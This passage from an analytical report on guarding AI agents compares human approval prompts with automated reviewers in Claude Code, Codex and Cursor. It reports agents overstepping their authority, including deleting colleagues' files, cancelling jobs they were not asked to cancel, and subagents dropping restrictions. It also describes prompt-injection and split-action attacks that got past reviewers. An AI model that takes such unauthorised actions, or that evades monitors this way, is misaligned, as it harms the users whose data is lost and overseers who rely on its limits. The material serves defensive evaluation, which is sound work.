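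Now suppose the agent asks to email out the whole customer list. Only one in 10,000 requests to email an attachment might be of this kind, but the harm could be $500,000, so the expected harm is $50 per request. Even a clerk who catches only 5 percent of the bad requests prevents an average of $2.50 of harm per request, at a cost of $0.25. The shop should ask for approval but not rely on it, since 95 percent of the bad requests would still go through. Removing the agent's access to the customer list would be far better.

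Extra prompts also make the useful ones less effective. Suppose the shop asks a clerk about that $50 risk early in the day, when the catch rate is 17 percent. The prompt prevents $8.50 of expected harm. If the shop asks about 50 order lookups first, and the clerk's attention falls as the testers' did, the catch rate drops to 5 percent and the same prompt prevents only $2.50. The stricter rule makes the shop less safe, because it gives up $6.00 of protection to check lookups that contain almost nothing to catch. It also costs $12.50 in the clerk's time.

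The full burden of a prompt is therefore *k* plus the harm from making people less attentive to other prompts. A shop's clerks may tire more slowly than Anthropic's testers. The shop could find out in much the same way, by occasionally adding a fake bad request to the queue that can't run even if the clerk approves it.

Designers can reduce approval prompts without weakening security by changing which actions need approval. OpenAI's *Auto-review* advises users who see too many routine requests to adjust the sandbox first, for instance by adding one scratch folder that the agent may write to. If users write rules, it recommends exact ones, such as a rule that allows running a project's tests, and warns that a rule allowing all of Python can remove the sandbox boundary. Authorising fixed dispatch notices in advance likewise lets the clerk concentrate on free-form emails.

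### How often to check a long task

Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Users Check?*, work out when an agent should pause during a multi-step task. They first watched eight people supervise real agents on five tasks, such as booking a trip and cooking in the video game Overcooked. The participants usually looked at the final result, searched the record from the beginning for the first mistake, told the agent how to fix it and waited while it redid everything from there. Seven of the eight disliked checking only at the end.

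The model turns this routine into expected time. Suppose the user has verified everything up to step *i* and will next check after step *j*. In slightly simplified notation, the expected time to finish the task correctly is

*T*(*i*, *j*) = *C* + *P*₀ × *V*(*j*) + Σₘ *P*ₘ × (*D*ₘ + *F*ₘ + *R*ₘ + *V*(*m* − 1))

*C* is the time the check takes. *P*₀ is the chance that every step since *i* was correct. *V*(*j*) is the expected time still needed from step *j* under the best schedule. The sum covers the cases where at least one step was wrong. *P*ₘ is the chance that the first mistake was at step *m*, *D*ₘ is the time to find it, *F*ₘ is the time to explain the correction, and *R*ₘ is the time to redo steps *m* to *j*. If each step succeeds with probability *q*, then *P*₀ = *q*^(*j* − *i*) and *P*ₘ = *q*^(*m* − *i* − 1) × (1 − *q*). The software finds the schedule with the lowest expected time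 by working backwards from the last step.

Frequent checks waste time on confirmations, but when checks are rare, errors take long searches to find and much of the work has to be repeated. The best spacing depends heavily on the agent's reliability, *q*. For a 16-step image-editing task, the best schedule under the model is to check after nearly every step if *q* is 0.70 or less, and only once, at the end, if *q* is 0.99.

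Zhou and colleagues then tested the schedule on 48 people, who supervised a simulated agent in shopping, image editing and Overcooked. Each person did every task both with the model's checkpoints and with a single check at the end. The checkpoints cut the average time by 13.5 percent, from 264.7 to 228.9 seconds, and 39 of the 48 people preferred them. Individual checks were also 38 percent shorter, because people had fewer steps to consider at once.

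Checkpoints cut the time by about 29 percent when the mistake came early and by about 2 percent when it came in the middle of the task, but they added 4.5 percent when it came late. People who can check only once or twice during a long task should probably do it early.

These numbers apply to a fairly unreliable agent. Zhou and colleagues assumed success rates of 87.5 to 93 percent per step, so the agent would finish a task of 8 to 16 steps correctly about a third of the time. Many current agents do much better on tasks this short, and under the model, more reliable agents need fewer checks to save time.

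The model largely leaves out safety, which is a separate reason to check. It counts only seconds and assumes that the agent can redo any step, but nobody can take back an email sent to the wrong person. It also assumes that people recognise a mistake when they see it. In the first study, participants failed to identify an existing mistake in 5 of 40 trials, even though their task was to find mistakes. Zhou and colleagues suggest mandatory checks before high-stakes actions, however reliable the agent seems. For the shop, those checks belong immediately before each irreversible call, while the model's schedule could determine how often people review work that can be restored.

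### What an approval should cover

A person can judge a request only if the screen shows what will happen. "Delete the temporary files" gives only the purpose, so the approver also needs to see the names of the 412 files that would be deleted. When a command deletes whatever folder a variable refers to, and the conversation doesn't contain the variable's value, Claude Code's reviewer can't tell what would be deleted, so it blocks the command until the agent writes out the actual path. A human approver needs the same level of detail. For a refund, the screen should show the amount, the destination and the order. For an email, it should show the address, the full text and every attachment.

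The description shown to the approver should come from trusted code that reads the tool call, because the agent's own account may be wrong even without an attack. In Zhou and colleagues' first study, the most frequent error was a mismatch between what the agent said it had done and what it did. One agent reported clicking July 4 as the start date of a hotel booking, while the screenshot showed July 9. A manipulated agent could mistake a transfer to a fraudster for a routine refund and describe it that way. Codex always asks for approval before an app call that the tool's developer has marked as destructive, but safety hints of this kind disagreed with Waghmare and Sufi's registry for about a quarter of tools.

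An approval should also cover only the call shown on the screen. When Codex's automated reviewer denies an action, the user can approve one retry of that exact action, but similar actions later need a new decision. Auto mode is similarly strict about permission given in conversation. Telling it "you can force-push" (overwrite a project's shared history) doesn't authorize a push unless the user also names the branch, and the approval then normally covers only one push. ChatGPT's "Always allow" button removes this protection for convenience, though OpenAI doesn't offer it for actions that need additional safety review or to members of managed workspaces.

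The software must then ensure that the approved call is the one that runs. If another program alters a command after auto mode's server has reviewed it, Claude Code can refuse to run the altered version. Auto mode also respects instructions given in conversation, such as not to deploy anything before a review. But an instruction can disappear when the software shortens a long conversation to save space, so Anthropic recommends a deny rule for anyone who needs a guarantee.

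Small design choices also affect what people approve. In Claude Code's terminal, the key combination that leaves plan mode approves the plan if the approval question is already on the screen. Approval screens can also lead a person to approve something other than what the agent then does.

EU payment law already requires this kind of precision. Under Article 5 of Delegated Regulation 2018/389, a bank that has to apply strong authentication to an online payment must show the payer the amount and the payee, and the authorisation code must be specific to both. If either changes, the code becomes invalid. Banks call this dynamic linking. A fraudster who obtains a code for a $50 payment to a shop can't use it to send $500 or to pay somebody else.

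The shop could treat its agent's refunds the same way. Its software would store the order, amount and destination that the clerk saw, issue an approval that works once for those values and expires after a few minutes, and reject any request that differs. In the camera purchase that Aviv and colleagues staged, the user approved a payment of up to $80 with no payee named. An approval that followed the European rule would have required a payee, but a user who believed the merchant's excuse might still have agreed to pay the $80.

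## Automated reviewers in place of a person

Several makers of coding agents now use an automated reviewer, a separate model that decides in place of a person whether a tool call may run. This avoids the boredom a person feels after fifty harmless requests, and in Anthropic's study of 1,053 testers, Claude Code's reviewer caught many more of the dangerous commands than the people did. In other tests, its miss rate ranged from under 6 percent to about 70 percent, depending mostly on how clearly the user had said what the agent was allowed to do.

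### How auto mode decides

In auto mode, Claude Code handles each tool call in a fixed order, which Anthropic documents in detail. Leaving out some exceptions, it works like this:

1. The software checks the user's own rules. A deny rule blocks a matching call, and a narrow allow rule lets one through.
2. Calls that only read, and edits to files inside the project, run without review. Anthropic's reasoning is that the user can check project edits later through version control.
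3. Other calls, such as shell commands and web requests, go to a fast filter. It gives a one-word verdict without reasoning, and its instructions tell it to block when in doubt.
4. If the filter flags a call, the model examines the same material again and reasons step by step before deciding.
5. A blocked call goes back to the agent with a reason, and the agent can look for a safer way to do the job.
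6. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, auto mode pauses and the user gets approval prompts again.

The reviewer has to judge whether the user authorised the action, which is a stricter test than whether the action would help. In one case from Anthropic's incident log, a user said "cancel my job", and the agent searched a shared cluster, picked the job with the most similar name and tried to cancel it. Auto mode should block that call, because the user never named the job and it may belong to a colleague.

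If the reviewer fails to return a verdict, Claude Code blocks the call. In an unattended run, nobody is there to take over after the third block. In March 2026, Claude Code ended the run at that point. By November, it refused the action and let the agent continue. A shop whose agent answers customers overnight would therefore need its own rule for when to stop it.

### What the reviewer doesn't read

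The reviewer receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. The software strips out the agent's explanations and the results that tools return.

Anthropic removes the agent's explanations from the reviewer's input so that the agent can't talk the reviewer into a bad decision, for instance by claiming that the user had implicitly approved something earlier. It removes the tool results because an attacker's text usually arrives in them. Suppose a file tells the agent to upload the project's passwords to a website, and the agent obeys. The reviewer never reads the file. It receives only a request to send passwords to an outside address, and it can block the call because the user didn't ask for that.

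The drawback is that the reviewer often can't check facts. If the agent asks to cancel job abc123 and the user never mentioned that job, the reviewer can't tell whether the agent found the ID in a list or made it up. Anthropic accepted this after trying alternatives. Adding the explanations and tool results made the reviewer worse at catching overeager actions. When the reviewer saw only the tool calls, it had the fewest misses but blocked things users had plainly requested.

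Anthropic has since restored some facts to the reviewer's input by having ordinary software collect them. Before a command that could discard unsaved work, Claude Code checks the project's Git status itself and passes the result to the reviewer. Anthropic reports that the reviewer also receives information about whether the destination of a code upload is public or private.

This design assumes that the user has the authority to approve the agent's actions. In the shop's chat window the user is a customer, so a reviewer built the same way would treat a liar's messages as authorisation. Stripping tool results would still protect the shop from a command hidden in a product review. To handle the false claim about a broken speaker, the shop would have to tell its reviewer that customers' messages are only claims and that permission comes from the shop's policy.

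### The error rates of March 2026

A reviewer's false-positive rate is the share of harmless actions it blocks, and its false-negative rate is the share of dangerous actions it lets through. Anthropic published both rates when it described auto mode's design.

| Test set | Error measured | Fast filter alone | Filter and reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic staff | False positives | 8.5% | 0.4% |
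| 52 real overeager actions | False negatives | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic data leaks | False negatives | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The reasoning step makes auto mode usable by cutting needless blocks from about 850 to 40 in 10,000 calls. But it also clears some dangerous calls that the filter had rightly flagged, so misses on overeager actions more than double.

The 17 percent figure comes from about nine misses in a sample of 52, so its 95 percent confidence interval runs from roughly 8 to 30 percent. The sample includes only overeager actions that an employee rejected or somebody flagged afterwards. It leaves out those that nobody noticed, which a reviewer might find harder to catch too. The reviewer in these tests ran on Sonnet 4.6, which Sonnet 5 has since replaced as the default.

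The 5.7 percent figure comes from a more reliable sample but measures something different, because the leaks were generated for the test. Uploading a password to an unknown server is suspicious regardless of what the user said. Overeager actions are harder to judge because the user did ask for something similar.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer had identified the danger but wrongly judged that the user had consented to it. It treated requests such as "clean up the PR", which asks for a tidier pull request, as permission to overwrite the project's shared history. Anthropic tried rewording the reviewer's instructions but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

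### Apollo Research's attacks

Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, spent two weeks inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. The attacks covered data theft, threats to safety and many other failures. Apollo gave Anthropic a set of attacks that had worked, and Anthropic strengthened the reviewer, mainly by giving it more information about the project. Apollo then tested the new version on attacks it had not shared with Anthropic.

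On those unseen attacks, the new reviewer caught about half of the ones the old reviewer had missed, but let through about 2 percent of the ones it had caught. Anthropic reports that the miss rate across the shared and unseen attacks combined fell from 12 to 7 percent.

The unseen attacks are the more convincing evidence, because Anthropic couldn't have tuned the reviewer to them. If the old reviewer also missed 12 percent of these, the new miss rate would be about 0.5 × 12 + 0.02 × 88 = 7.8 percent, so the improvement seems to have carried over almost fully to new attacks. Apollo built the attacks to be more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted, and Anthropic warns against reading 7 percent as the miss rate in ordinary use.

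### Harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic's comparison of real sessions seems closer to what a buyer would want to know. Serious unrequested harm occurred in 6.3 percent of sessions under manual approval and 2.4 percent under auto mode. "Serious" meant 7 or above on a scale from 0, for a reversible change in the local workspace, to 10, for company-wide irreversible harm such as leaking all the source code. The gap held at every severity level Anthropic tested.

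Users were not randomly assigned to auto mode. It was not yet the default, so those who used it had chosen to, and they may have differed from the others in skill or in how much damage their agents could do.

Both percentages are also shares of only the sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, so they could differ even if the two modes were equally dangerous. Suppose each mode had 10,000 sessions, six of which involved serious harm. If the systems flagged 95 manual sessions and 250 auto mode sessions, including all the harmful ones, the shares would be 6/95 = 6.3 percent and 6/250 = 2.4 percent. The bias could also favor manual mode and hide part of auto mode's advantage. Randomly assigning willing users to a mode and counting harm per session or per task would show whether auto mode is safer.

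### Codex and Cursor

OpenAI and Cursor both call their versions Auto-review, but the two products send different calls to the reviewer and give it different information.

| | Claude Code, auto mode | Codex, Auto-review | Cursor, Auto-review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls reviewed | Most calls other than reads and project edits | Requests to cross the sandbox boundary | Calls that are not on the user's allowlist and don't run in the sandbox |
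| What the reviewer reads | User's messages and tool calls | Those, plus tool results and the agent's visible messages | The current request, the call and any files it chooses to open |
| After blocks | User takes over after 3 in a row or 20 in a session | Turn ends after 3 in a row or 10 of the last 50 | User decides if the agent still wants to proceed |
| Misses in the maker's own tests | 17% of overeager actions, 5.7% of synthetic leaks | 9.7% of synthetic overeager actions, 0.7% of synthetic injections | Not published |

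Codex relies more on its sandbox. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox. The other 720 would each have interrupted a person in manual mode, but went to the reviewer instead, which denied seven. The agent found a safer way to continue after four of the denials and stopped to ask a person after the other three.

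The 0.7 percent miss rate for injections covers attacks that run code, steal secrets or upload data. When Trębacz and colleagues include destructive deletions and data tampering, the rate rises to 9.8 percent. They say the reviewer mostly allowed these actions because it judged them not serious enough to stop, and that the researchers often agreed. Even if so, an organization worried about lasting damage would want the deletions reported separately.

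Cursor made its reviewer the recommended default in May 2026. According to Cursor's *Run Modes*, it runs on small, fast models, currently Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite with Claude Haiku as a fallback. The reviewer can open a script before deciding whether the agent may run it, whereas Claude Code's reviewer judges from the conversation it is given.

In *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, Gomes and McPeak describe how Cursor tested this reviewer on 6,122 labelled actions from about 12 hours of its developers' work, plus synthetic cases of rarer dangers. They also ran the same case many times. If the results were split, such as six allowed and four blocked, they usually took that as a sign that the policy was unclear and tightened it. The reviewer blocks about 4 percent of the actions it examines, and about 7 percent of chats include at least one interruption. These figures show that the feature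 is convenient, but we can't tell how much danger it stops without a miss rate.

Cursor's *Auto-review Run Mode* tells users to treat the feature as "best-effort convenience, not a security boundary". For strict control, Cursor recommends a mode in which only listed actions run without approval.

### The argument for replacing the person

The case for automated review is that people tire of approval prompts and many turn them off, so the realistic alternative to an automated reviewer is often no review. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of OpenAI's own staff had let Codex run any command that begins with "python".

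Reviewers have also stopped real accidents. At Anthropic, auto mode blocked an agent that was about to kill processes across roughly two thousand containers and had queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs running on hundreds of GPUs. In July 2026, GPT-5.6 unexpectedly deleted some users' files. OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux said this happened most often when full access was on and there was neither a sandbox nor automated review (quoted in Willison, 2026). A sandbox alone might have prevented those deletions, so they are weaker evidence for automated review.

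Anthropic concedes that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who already reads every command carefully. It recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

### The argument against relying on it

A reviewer is also a language model, so it too may fail to resist manipulation. OpenAI's human and automated testers found cases where they could mislead Auto-review into approving a command. Trębacz and colleagues are fixing these cases but don't expect this kind of system to offer firm guarantees. Still, in the Trajectory Labs evaluation, review stopped most of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded against Codex.

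The reviewer may also make the same mistakes as the agent. Suppose an agent attempts a harmful call in 2 percent of its tasks. If the reviewer misses 7 percent of those calls at random, 0.14 percent of tasks end in harm. But if the agent makes the calls because it lacks some fact that the reviewer also lacks, the reviewer will miss nearly all of them, and the rate will stay close to 2 percent.

There is good evidence that automated reviewers can allow unauthorised actions. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code 128 deliberately vague requests, such as cancelling stale jobs on a system where other people's jobs had similar names. Its auto mode let through 115 of the 142 unauthorised actions, or 81 percent. Some were edits inside the project, which auto mode doesn't review. The reviewer allowed 64 of the 91 unauthorised actions that reached it, or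 70 percent. Ji and colleagues say these figures don't contradict Anthropic's 17 percent, which came from ordinary work, because their tasks deliberately put permitted and forbidden targets side by side.

Seven months later, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, ran the same requests through newer versions of Claude Code and Codex and through Alibaba's Qwen Code. Claude Code's reviewer approved 54 percent of the out-of-scope actions, Codex's approved 93 percent and Qwen Code's approved 80 percent. Of the 143 such actions, 132 broke a rule that appeared in neither the user's request nor any tool result. In one task, the user asked the agent to delete old experiment files but didn't say whose. The agent proposed deleting a colleague's files, and the reviewer approved.

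Users often leave rules about a task's scope unstated, and a second model can't supply them. Yang and colleagues then added a sentence to each request stating which environment, owner and component the task covered. On the same recorded actions, the reviewers' miss rates fell from 67–92 percent to 8–26 percent, and they blocked fewer legitimate actions. Giving the sentence to the agents helped more than giving it to the reviewers. When the agents repeated the whole tasks with it, they proposed no out-of-scope actions in 384 runs.

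When Yang and colleagues replaced Codex's reviewer with the stronger GPT-5.6 Sol, misses rose from 77 to 82 out of 84, even though Trębacz and colleagues had found that more powerful models judged risk and intent better in OpenAI's tests. Even with the rules stated, Codex's reviewer sometimes identified an action as unauthorised and approved it anyway. In one run it did this with 16 actions, and its written reasons for 15 of them mentioned reversibility or limited scale. If a reviewer approves unauthorised actions because they seem reversible, preventing lasting harm depends on whether they can actually be undone.

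The study also measured the effect of hiding tool results from the reviewer. In a common test procedure with the rules stated, reviewers that couldn't read the results missed 60 percent of the out-of-scope job cancellations, since a job number doesn't show who owns the job. Reviewers that could read them missed 4 percent. Yang and colleagues didn't test attackers who adapt to the reviewer, and they put no hostile text in what it read, so their figures don't measure the benefit Anthropic sought by hiding tool results.

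Most of the favourable evidence comes from companies that sell the products. Anthropic arranged the Apollo and Trajectory Labs tests and published the results, and OpenAI and Cursor tested their own products. The results of the two university-led studies are much less favourable, but they used one set of tasks built to be ambiguous. Nobody has published an independent miss rate for ordinary work. The evidence supports using an automated reviewer instead of a tired person or no check at all, but not instead of an attentive owner who knows which files belong to whom.

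### A lower rate with no upper limit

Even an excellent reviewer doesn't limit the damage from a call it misses. Suppose the shop's agent can read all 20,000 customer records and send emails to any address. Over a year, attackers manipulate it into ten attempts to email out everything it can read. If the reviewer misses 7 percent of such calls, independently each time, the chance that it lets at least one through is 1 − 0.93¹⁰, or about 52 percent, and a single missed call exposes all 20,000 customers.

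The shop could instead issue the agent a token that opens only one customer's records in each conversation. Even if every attempt then succeeded, ten attempts could expose at most ten customers' records.

| Protection | Chance of at least one leak | Average customers exposed | Most customers exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| Reviewer that misses 7% | 52% | About 10,300 | 20,000 |
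| One-customer token | 100% | 10 | 10 |
| Both | 52% | 0.7 | 10 |

Reducing the miss rate to 1 percent would lower the chance of a leak to about 10 percent and leave the last column unchanged. The chance of a leak is less certain than it appears in the table, because misses may not be independent. If the reviewer always gives the same verdict on the same kind of call, the risk over ten identical attempts could be as low as 7 percent, but an attacker who found a call that passes could repeat it. The limit of ten customers does not depend on the miss rate or on whether misses are independent.

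Products that offer automated review usually offer fixed limits as well. Anthropic's *Configure auto mode* explains that Claude Code applies deny rules before the reviewer examines a call, so the reviewer can't overrule them. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes a similar arrangement inside the company, where Auto-review works alongside a mandatory sandbox and a network policy that permits expected destinations and requires approval for unfamiliar ones.

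Auto mode's "hard denies" depend partly on the reviewer's judgement. Anthropic designed the reviewer never to approve certain actions, such as sending secrets to an outside server, even when the user asks. But the reviewer still has to recognise those actions, and it can make mistakes. A credential that can't open the customer list is a fixed limit because it works without that judgement. With that credential in place, the shop could use a reviewer for free-form replies to customers, where code can check the address but can't tell whether the text promises something the shop never agreed to.

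## How permitted actions combine into lasting harm

A reviewer that judges each tool call separately can approve every step of a task and still let through an irreversible disclosure. A shop that sorts its agent's tools by reversibility and authorises a few harmless emails in advance is assuming, often wrongly, that a series of acceptable actions has an acceptable result.

### The auditor's report

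*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives a counterexample. A user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the external auditor only the summary totals. An instruction planted in a supplier's note leads the agent to copy the invoices' individual rows into a file named report.csv, which it then tries to email to the auditor.

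Copying the rows does no harm by itself, because the file is private and the user can delete it. The email also looks fine, since the user permitted the tool, approved the recipient and expects a report. But once the auditor has the invoice rows, restoring a backup can't undo the disclosure.

The email was never reversible. The user authorised it in advance because sending totals would do little harm, but the copying step then changed what the agent sent. Hossain and colleagues call this a cumulative violation. A reviewer can recognise it only by relating the call to earlier steps, whereas a local violation, such as a transfer to a forbidden recipient, is visible in the call itself. A clerk could catch the problem here by opening the attachment and remembering the restriction, but not from the address and file name alone.

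### When undoing each step is enough

When each action in a sequence can be undone, the whole sequence can sometimes be undone too. Suppose one action takes a shop's records from state *s*₀ to *s*₁, and another takes them from *s*₁ to *s*₂. If the reverse plan *r*₂ leads from *s*₂ back to *s*₁, and *r*₁ leads from *s*₁ back to *s*₀, then running *r*₂ and then *r*₁ restores the original state. The same reasoning applies to any number of steps, so if an agent makes forty edits in a sandbox with snapshots, the user can undo them all.

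A sequence of changes can be undone only if nothing outside the sequence has reacted to them and every undo window is still open. If each edit has a one-hour window and the agent works for three hours, a review at the end comes too late to undo edits from the first two hours.

Compensable actions also need an aggregate cap, because their costs add up.

### Reading and then sending

The most dangerous combination is probably reading private data and then sending messages out, since an agent can leak the data using two ordinary tools. Rules against this combination are older than AI agents. In *Enforceable Security Policies*, Fred Schneider (2000) describes a monitor that stops a program from sending messages after it has read a file. The monitor starts in a "no file read" state, switches to "file read" at the first read, and rejects every message from then on.

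This rule is too strict for the shop's agent, which must look up an order before answering a question about it. Meta's Rule of Two is more flexible, but it also applies within a session. Suppose the agent saves a customer's address in a notes file on Monday and emails the notes to a supplier on Tuesday. If the software doesn't keep a record that the notes contain private data, Tuesday's session may look harmless. That record therefore has to stay with the data after the session ends.

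### Splitting a total or changing it later

*Compositional Policy Violations* (Kurady, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) describes a purchasing agent that may spend up to $100 at a time and $250 a day. Three $90 purchases would each pass the first check, but their $270 total would break the daily limit. A cap on total spending, enforced in code, prevents this. Splitting can also defeat an approval gate. If a shop's clerk reviews only refunds above $50, a fraudster who wants $180 can avoid review by making four claims of $45. The gate should instead apply the threshold to each customer's running total, though that still fails if the fraudster uses four identities.

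A check can also come too early. In an insurance example from Kurady and colleagues, staff must refer an account to a manager if its past losses exceed $250,000. The first document shows $210,000, so the account passes. A later document adds $75,000, but nothing repeats the check, and the insurer issues an automatic quote for an account with $285,000 in losses. Checking the final total just before issuing the quote would prevent this. The paper describes how these failures happen but reports no experiments that measure how often they occur.

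### Edits that set off other systems

An edit that can be undone in the shop's database can still have lasting effects elsewhere. Suppose the shop's software automatically emails a customer's order history to any new address on the account. An impostor persuades the agent to change the address, and a clerk changes it back five minutes later, but by then the impostor has the order history.

Waghmare and Sufi let an organisation treat some edits as restorable if it saves a copy first, but don't extend this to automation those edits trigger. Their tests also don't show that their classifier can recognise hidden automation. The shop therefore has to find out for itself which other systems react when each field changes. It could then hold those reactions until the undo window closes. With a one-hour hold, the clerk could have cancelled the email as well as correcting the address.

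### Restrictions lost between agents

A restriction can also be lost when one agent hands work to another. *MasDrift* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 600 office tasks and no attacker. Each task asked for something to be prepared but reserved certain actions for the user's approval. For example, an agent might have to prepare a batch of supplier payments without issuing them, although the payment tool was available. The results below are averages over five models.

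| Arrangement | Tasks with a reserved action | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 0.4% | 85.1% |
| Several agents working as peers | 0.7% | 86.1% |
| Supervisors directing workers | 11.7% | 97.1% |

Supervisors helped the agents finish more work, but the agents also overstepped much more often. They took reserved actions in 2.7 percent of tasks with one level of supervision and in 19.8 percent with three. When a restriction was lost, more than seven times in ten it was lost at the first handoff, when the lead agent restated the task.

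The choice of worker model also mattered. With GPT-5.6 Sol in every role, supervised teams took reserved actions in 1.0 percent of tasks. When the much weaker GPT-5.4 Nano did the work under Sol's direction, the rate rose to 24.9 percent. Sol's handoffs often dropped the restriction in both cases, but when Sol was the worker, it usually avoided the reserved actions anyway. An organization that tests only its lead model could easily miss this difference.

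A real accident in July 2026 may have been similar. According to eWeek's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data*, developer Joey Kudish said Sol finished his task and then began a cleanup he hadn't requested. A subagent received a wrong or incomplete path and deleted files from his home directory. He recovered them from backups.

A handoff between agents can weaken a restriction even while mentioning it. In an example from *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026), one agent notes that a document still needs security approval before anyone shares it. The handoff calls the approval a formality to complete later, and the next agent acknowledges that the approval is missing but asks to send the document anyway.

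Sun and colleagues then gave each of 64 handoffs, most of them already damaged, to two models. The models chose a forbidden action 85.2 percent of the time, but never after the researchers had restored the full restriction. The 85.2 percent rate is partly due to the set-up, because the models had instructions to treat the handoff as authoritative and not to let mere caveats stop them. Telling them to check for authorisation reduced forbidden actions to 1.6 percent but did not repair the handoffs, so another agent without that instruction could make the same mistake.

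Xu and colleagues compared two defences. The first derived a policy from the user's original request, kept it outside the team of agents and checked every call against it. This reduced reserved actions for every set of models and blocked at most 3.5 percent of the calls the task required. The second passed the policy from agent to agent, and each agent could narrow it but not widen it. This eliminated reserved actions but blocked up to 54.5 percent of required calls, because agents narrowed the policy without knowing what later work would need.

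*DelegateGuard* (2026) also allows authority only to narrow as it is delegated, in purpose, kinds of data, operations, destinations and further delegation. This is a sound upper limit on a subagent's authority. Xu and colleagues' results suggest that the original request, not the delegating agent, should determine how far to narrow it.

### Tracking what the agent has done

To catch these combinations, the software has to keep a record of what the agent has read, which data each file derives from, who has gained access and how much the agent has spent. Hossain and colleagues' monitor records tool calls and their effects as they happen and does not use the agent's own account of them.

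When the agent writes a file, the monitor gives it the ancestry of everything that went into it:

*L*(*z′*) ⊇ *L*(*z*₁) ∪ … ∪ *L*(*zₖ*)

Here *z′* is the new file, *z*₁ to *zₖ* are the inputs the monitor observed, and *L* is the set of sources from which an item derives. The file report.csv therefore remains linked to the invoice rows, whatever the agent names it. A file of totals would also be linked to those rows, because the totals are computed from them. To tell a permitted summary from a forbidden copy, the monitor also needs information about how the agent produced the file.

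Before a consequential call, the monitor works out the call's combined effect and compares it with the user's original restriction. It returns one of three verdicts:

- **Unknown:** the record is too incomplete to judge the call.
- **Violation:** the record is complete, and the combined effect breaks the restriction.
- **Allowed:** the record is complete, and the monitor finds no violation.

The monitor first checks whether the evidence is complete, so it never treats missing evidence as proof of safety. In the version that Hossain and colleagues tested as a gate, a result of either "unknown" or "violation" blocked the call.

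Commercial software has begun to track data in a similar way. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) announces that the company has added FIDES, the data-labelling system, to its Agent Framework. Labels can also make approval prompts unnecessary. In Microsoft's example, an agent can send Marco a summary of a colleague's email without asking, as long as Marco was copied on the original.

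### How well tracking works

Hossain and colleagues tested the monitor on 120 points where a call would complete a violation. It detected 107 (89.2 percent), returned "unknown" for six and allowed seven. A gate that also blocked unknowns would have stopped 113. The monitor detected 95 percent of local violations and 86 percent of cumulative ones. Among 120 harmless calls, it raised five false alarms and returned "unknown" for two.

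In separate runs under attack, the gate cut the number with an unsafe effect from 52 to 6 out of 120 for an agent using Llama 3.1 8B, and from 58 to 7 for an agent using Qwen3-8B. With the gate, each agent completed four fewer of its 120 harmless runs. Both models are small and old, and a current agent would probably attempt fewer unsafe actions even without the gate. The tests also used only 24 attack templates, each with several variations, so the results provide less independent evidence than the number of runs suggests.

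The researchers then removed parts of the monitor and made its job harder. The table gives results for the Llama agent.

| Condition | Cumulative violations detected, of 80 | Attacked runs with an unsafe effect, of 120 |
|---|---|---|
| Full monitor | 69 | 6 |
| No record of which files derive from which | 48 | 18 |
| No memory of earlier steps | 16 | 31 |
| No comparison with the user's restriction | 30 | 27 |
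| Attacks adapted to the monitor | 60 | 12 |
| Incomplete records of tool activity | 51 | 8 |

Without a memory of earlier steps, the monitor missed four in five cumulative violations. When its records were incomplete, the monitor let through only two more unsafe effects than the full version did, because the gate blocked calls it couldn't evaluate, but the completion rate for harmless tasks fell to 76.7 percent. An organization whose tools don't report everything they do would therefore have many harmless tasks interrupted.

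A simpler running total can be enough when the restriction concerns quantity. In *Local Allow, Global Deny*, Pandey, Jain and colleagues (2026) gave agents a calendar task in which the user had consented to limited disclosure. Without a guard, an agent using Qwen3-30B exceeded the limit in 22 of 60 runs. With a guard that compared each action with the task's purpose, it still exceeded the limit in 20 of 60. A guard that tracked total disclosure prevented every violation and blocked none of the 60 harmless runs. An agent using Gemma-4 never exceeded the limit, even without a guard.

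### Showing a person the combined effect

Hossain and colleagues also studied whether people make better decisions when they see the monitor's evidence. They assigned 80 volunteers evenly to four approval screens. Each person judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe, for a total of 960 decisions.

| Approval screen | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
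| Ordinary prompt | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact details of the call | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Details, original restriction and full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts with a combined statement of consequences | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

In the invoice case, the combined statement showed that the agent had built the attachment from raw invoice rows and that approval would send it to the auditor. This wasn't labeled as a violation, so the person still had to compare the statement with the restriction shown above it.

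Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. It is uncertain whether the combined statement works better than the log. After adjusting for differences between tasks and people, the researchers estimated that the statement reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with the log, but the 95 percent credible interval ran from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. For violations that depended on several linked steps, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with the combined statement and 7 of 30 with the log.

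These volunteers caught far more than the 13.6 percent that Anthropic's testers caught, probably in part because judging requests was their only task and half the requests were unsafe. A clerk who sees one bad request in several hundred would be less alert. The statement could also mislead people if the monitor got the facts wrong, but the study didn't test this.

### Replaying recorded runs

Waghmare and Sufi examined what a session-aware gate would have done in 2,158 recorded runs of Claude 3.7 Sonnet from AgentDojo and τ²-bench. Their gate treats an outgoing call as irreversible once the agent has read data, unless every destination is on an allow-list. They compared it with a simple read/write rule, which asks for approval when a call changes something.

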